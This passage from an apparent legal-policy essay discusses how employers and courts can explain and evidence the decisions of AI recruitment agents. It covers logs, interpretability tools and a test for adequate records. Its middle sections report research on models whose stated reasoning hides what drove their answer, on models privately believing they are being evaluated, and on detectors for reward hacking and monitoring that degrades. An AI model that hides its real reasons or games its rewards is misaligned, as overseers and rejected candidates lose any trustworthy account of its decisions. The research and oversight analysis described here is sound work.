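| The agent's stated reasoning | The reasons the model wrote down as it worked | Often useful, but it may leave out what actually determined the result |
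| Tools that read internal activity | Information inside the model, including some that it did not write down | Useful as a lead to investigate, but still experimental |

The log contains the question, the reply and the mistaken note about the Portuguese qualification, so anyone who reads them together can see the error. The log is much less helpful to a candidate whose answers the agent recorded correctly but who still ranked 63rd. It shows the answers used in the ranking and the resulting rank, but not how the model compared candidates.

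The agent's stated reasoning may only partly fill this gap. Language models commonly write out intermediate steps before they act, and a recruitment agent might write that a candidate has "less payroll experience than the others". Research on whether such text reflects how the model reached its answer has had mixed results. The text is often informative, particularly when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps. But models sometimes rely on something in their input, such as a hint at the answer, without mentioning it. A recruitment agent could likewise cite a candidate's experience when the candidate's age determined its decision.

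Stated reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. A company that had found an agent's stated reasons to be accurate would have to test them again after changing the model.

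Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models trained together. The first takes a long list of numbers that records a model's internal activity at one moment and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not state this in its output.

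The tool can also show that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. Such evidence would interest a rejected candidate who suspected discrimination, but it would not prove that gender affected the ranking, because a model can hold information without using it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they used other methods to check their findings.

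Other tools only raise an alarm. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes detectors for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing its task properly. Such an alarm could prompt an overseer to stop an agent, but it would not give a candidate a reason for their rejection.

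Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain its models completely to more immediate safety work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. An employer is worse placed than either laboratory, because companies that use an agent as an online service usually cannot see the model's internal activity.

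The AEPD recommends recording the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness, so that a company can repeat a decision. The company could also use these records to rerun the ranking with one fact changed. Suppose the candidate makes the shortlist in 1 of 20 reruns with "no certificate" and in 15 of 20 with the certificate recorded. The company can then tell the candidate that the note very probably kept them off the shortlist, whatever reasons the agent wrote down. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested that a similar kind of explanation might be sufficient. This method works only if the company saved the data at the time, because the online profiles the agent read may have changed.

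### When a log is adequate evidence

Courts and regulators will often have to rely on an agent's records. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but even a complete and tamper-proof log may not settle the question before a court. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a test for when such a record can support a finding of fact.

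A record E is enough to answer a yes-or-no question D only if some procedure f gives the true answer from the record alone, so that f(E) = D in every case the question covers. Suppose a court asks whether a human could have stopped an AI agent from rejecting job candidates. Two companies have identical logs, which show that the agent ranked the candidates on Monday and sent the rejection emails on Tuesday. Only one company gave its manager a button to stop the emails. The true answer therefore differs between the companies, and no procedure can get both right from the logs alone.

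Janssen argues that an adequate record must classify events in legally relevant terms and show the relationship between events on which the answer to a legal question depends, and that an ordinary log may not do either. For example, a candidate might mention a serious illness while answering the agent's questions, and a court might later ask whether health data reached the ranking step. An ordinary log would show that the agent read the reply and later ranked the candidates. An adequate record would label the reply as containing health data and show whether the ranking step received the reply or a note based on it.

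The test is close to a truism, since no record can prove what it does not contain. Janssen accepts that the test would be trivial if companies' records already included these details, and plans an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer the same questions from different kinds of record. The report does not yet include results. The test can still help a company design its logs, because it implies that recording more events will not help if the labels and connections are missing. A record that meets the test could still be false, and Janssen does not claim that meeting it proves compliance with Article 14.

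A record that passes Janssen's test may still not explain the ranking. The test covers particular events and how they are connected, and expressly excludes explainability. The record can show that the candidate's health data reached the ranking step, but not whether the candidate would have ranked higher without it. That depends on how the model used the data, which the log does not record.

### Do agents strengthen the necessity argument?

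The argument that oversight requires explanation is more plausible for AI agents in one respect. If an agent screens job applicants and the hiring manager never sees the files of those it rejected, the manager needs some account of what the agent did.

For the Portuguese qualification, however, that account did not need to include the model's reasons. The manager needed to see the candidate's reply beside the agent's note before the rejection went out. Agents therefore strengthen the case for making each step traceable and for limiting what an agent may do before a person has checked its work.

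They also make it much harder to satisfy the strong version of the argument, under which every output needs a reason. Nobody can yet obtain reliably faithful reasons for thousands of steps, and no manager would have time to read them. Someone who accepts the strong version should conclude that companies may not let agents reject candidates by themselves. That position is defensible for hiring, where a mistake matters to the candidate and the employer will probably never notice it. But Article 14 does not forbid this, and for an agent that only searches for candidates and drafts questions, an employer could comply by keeping good records, testing the agent's limits and having a person decide whom to reject.
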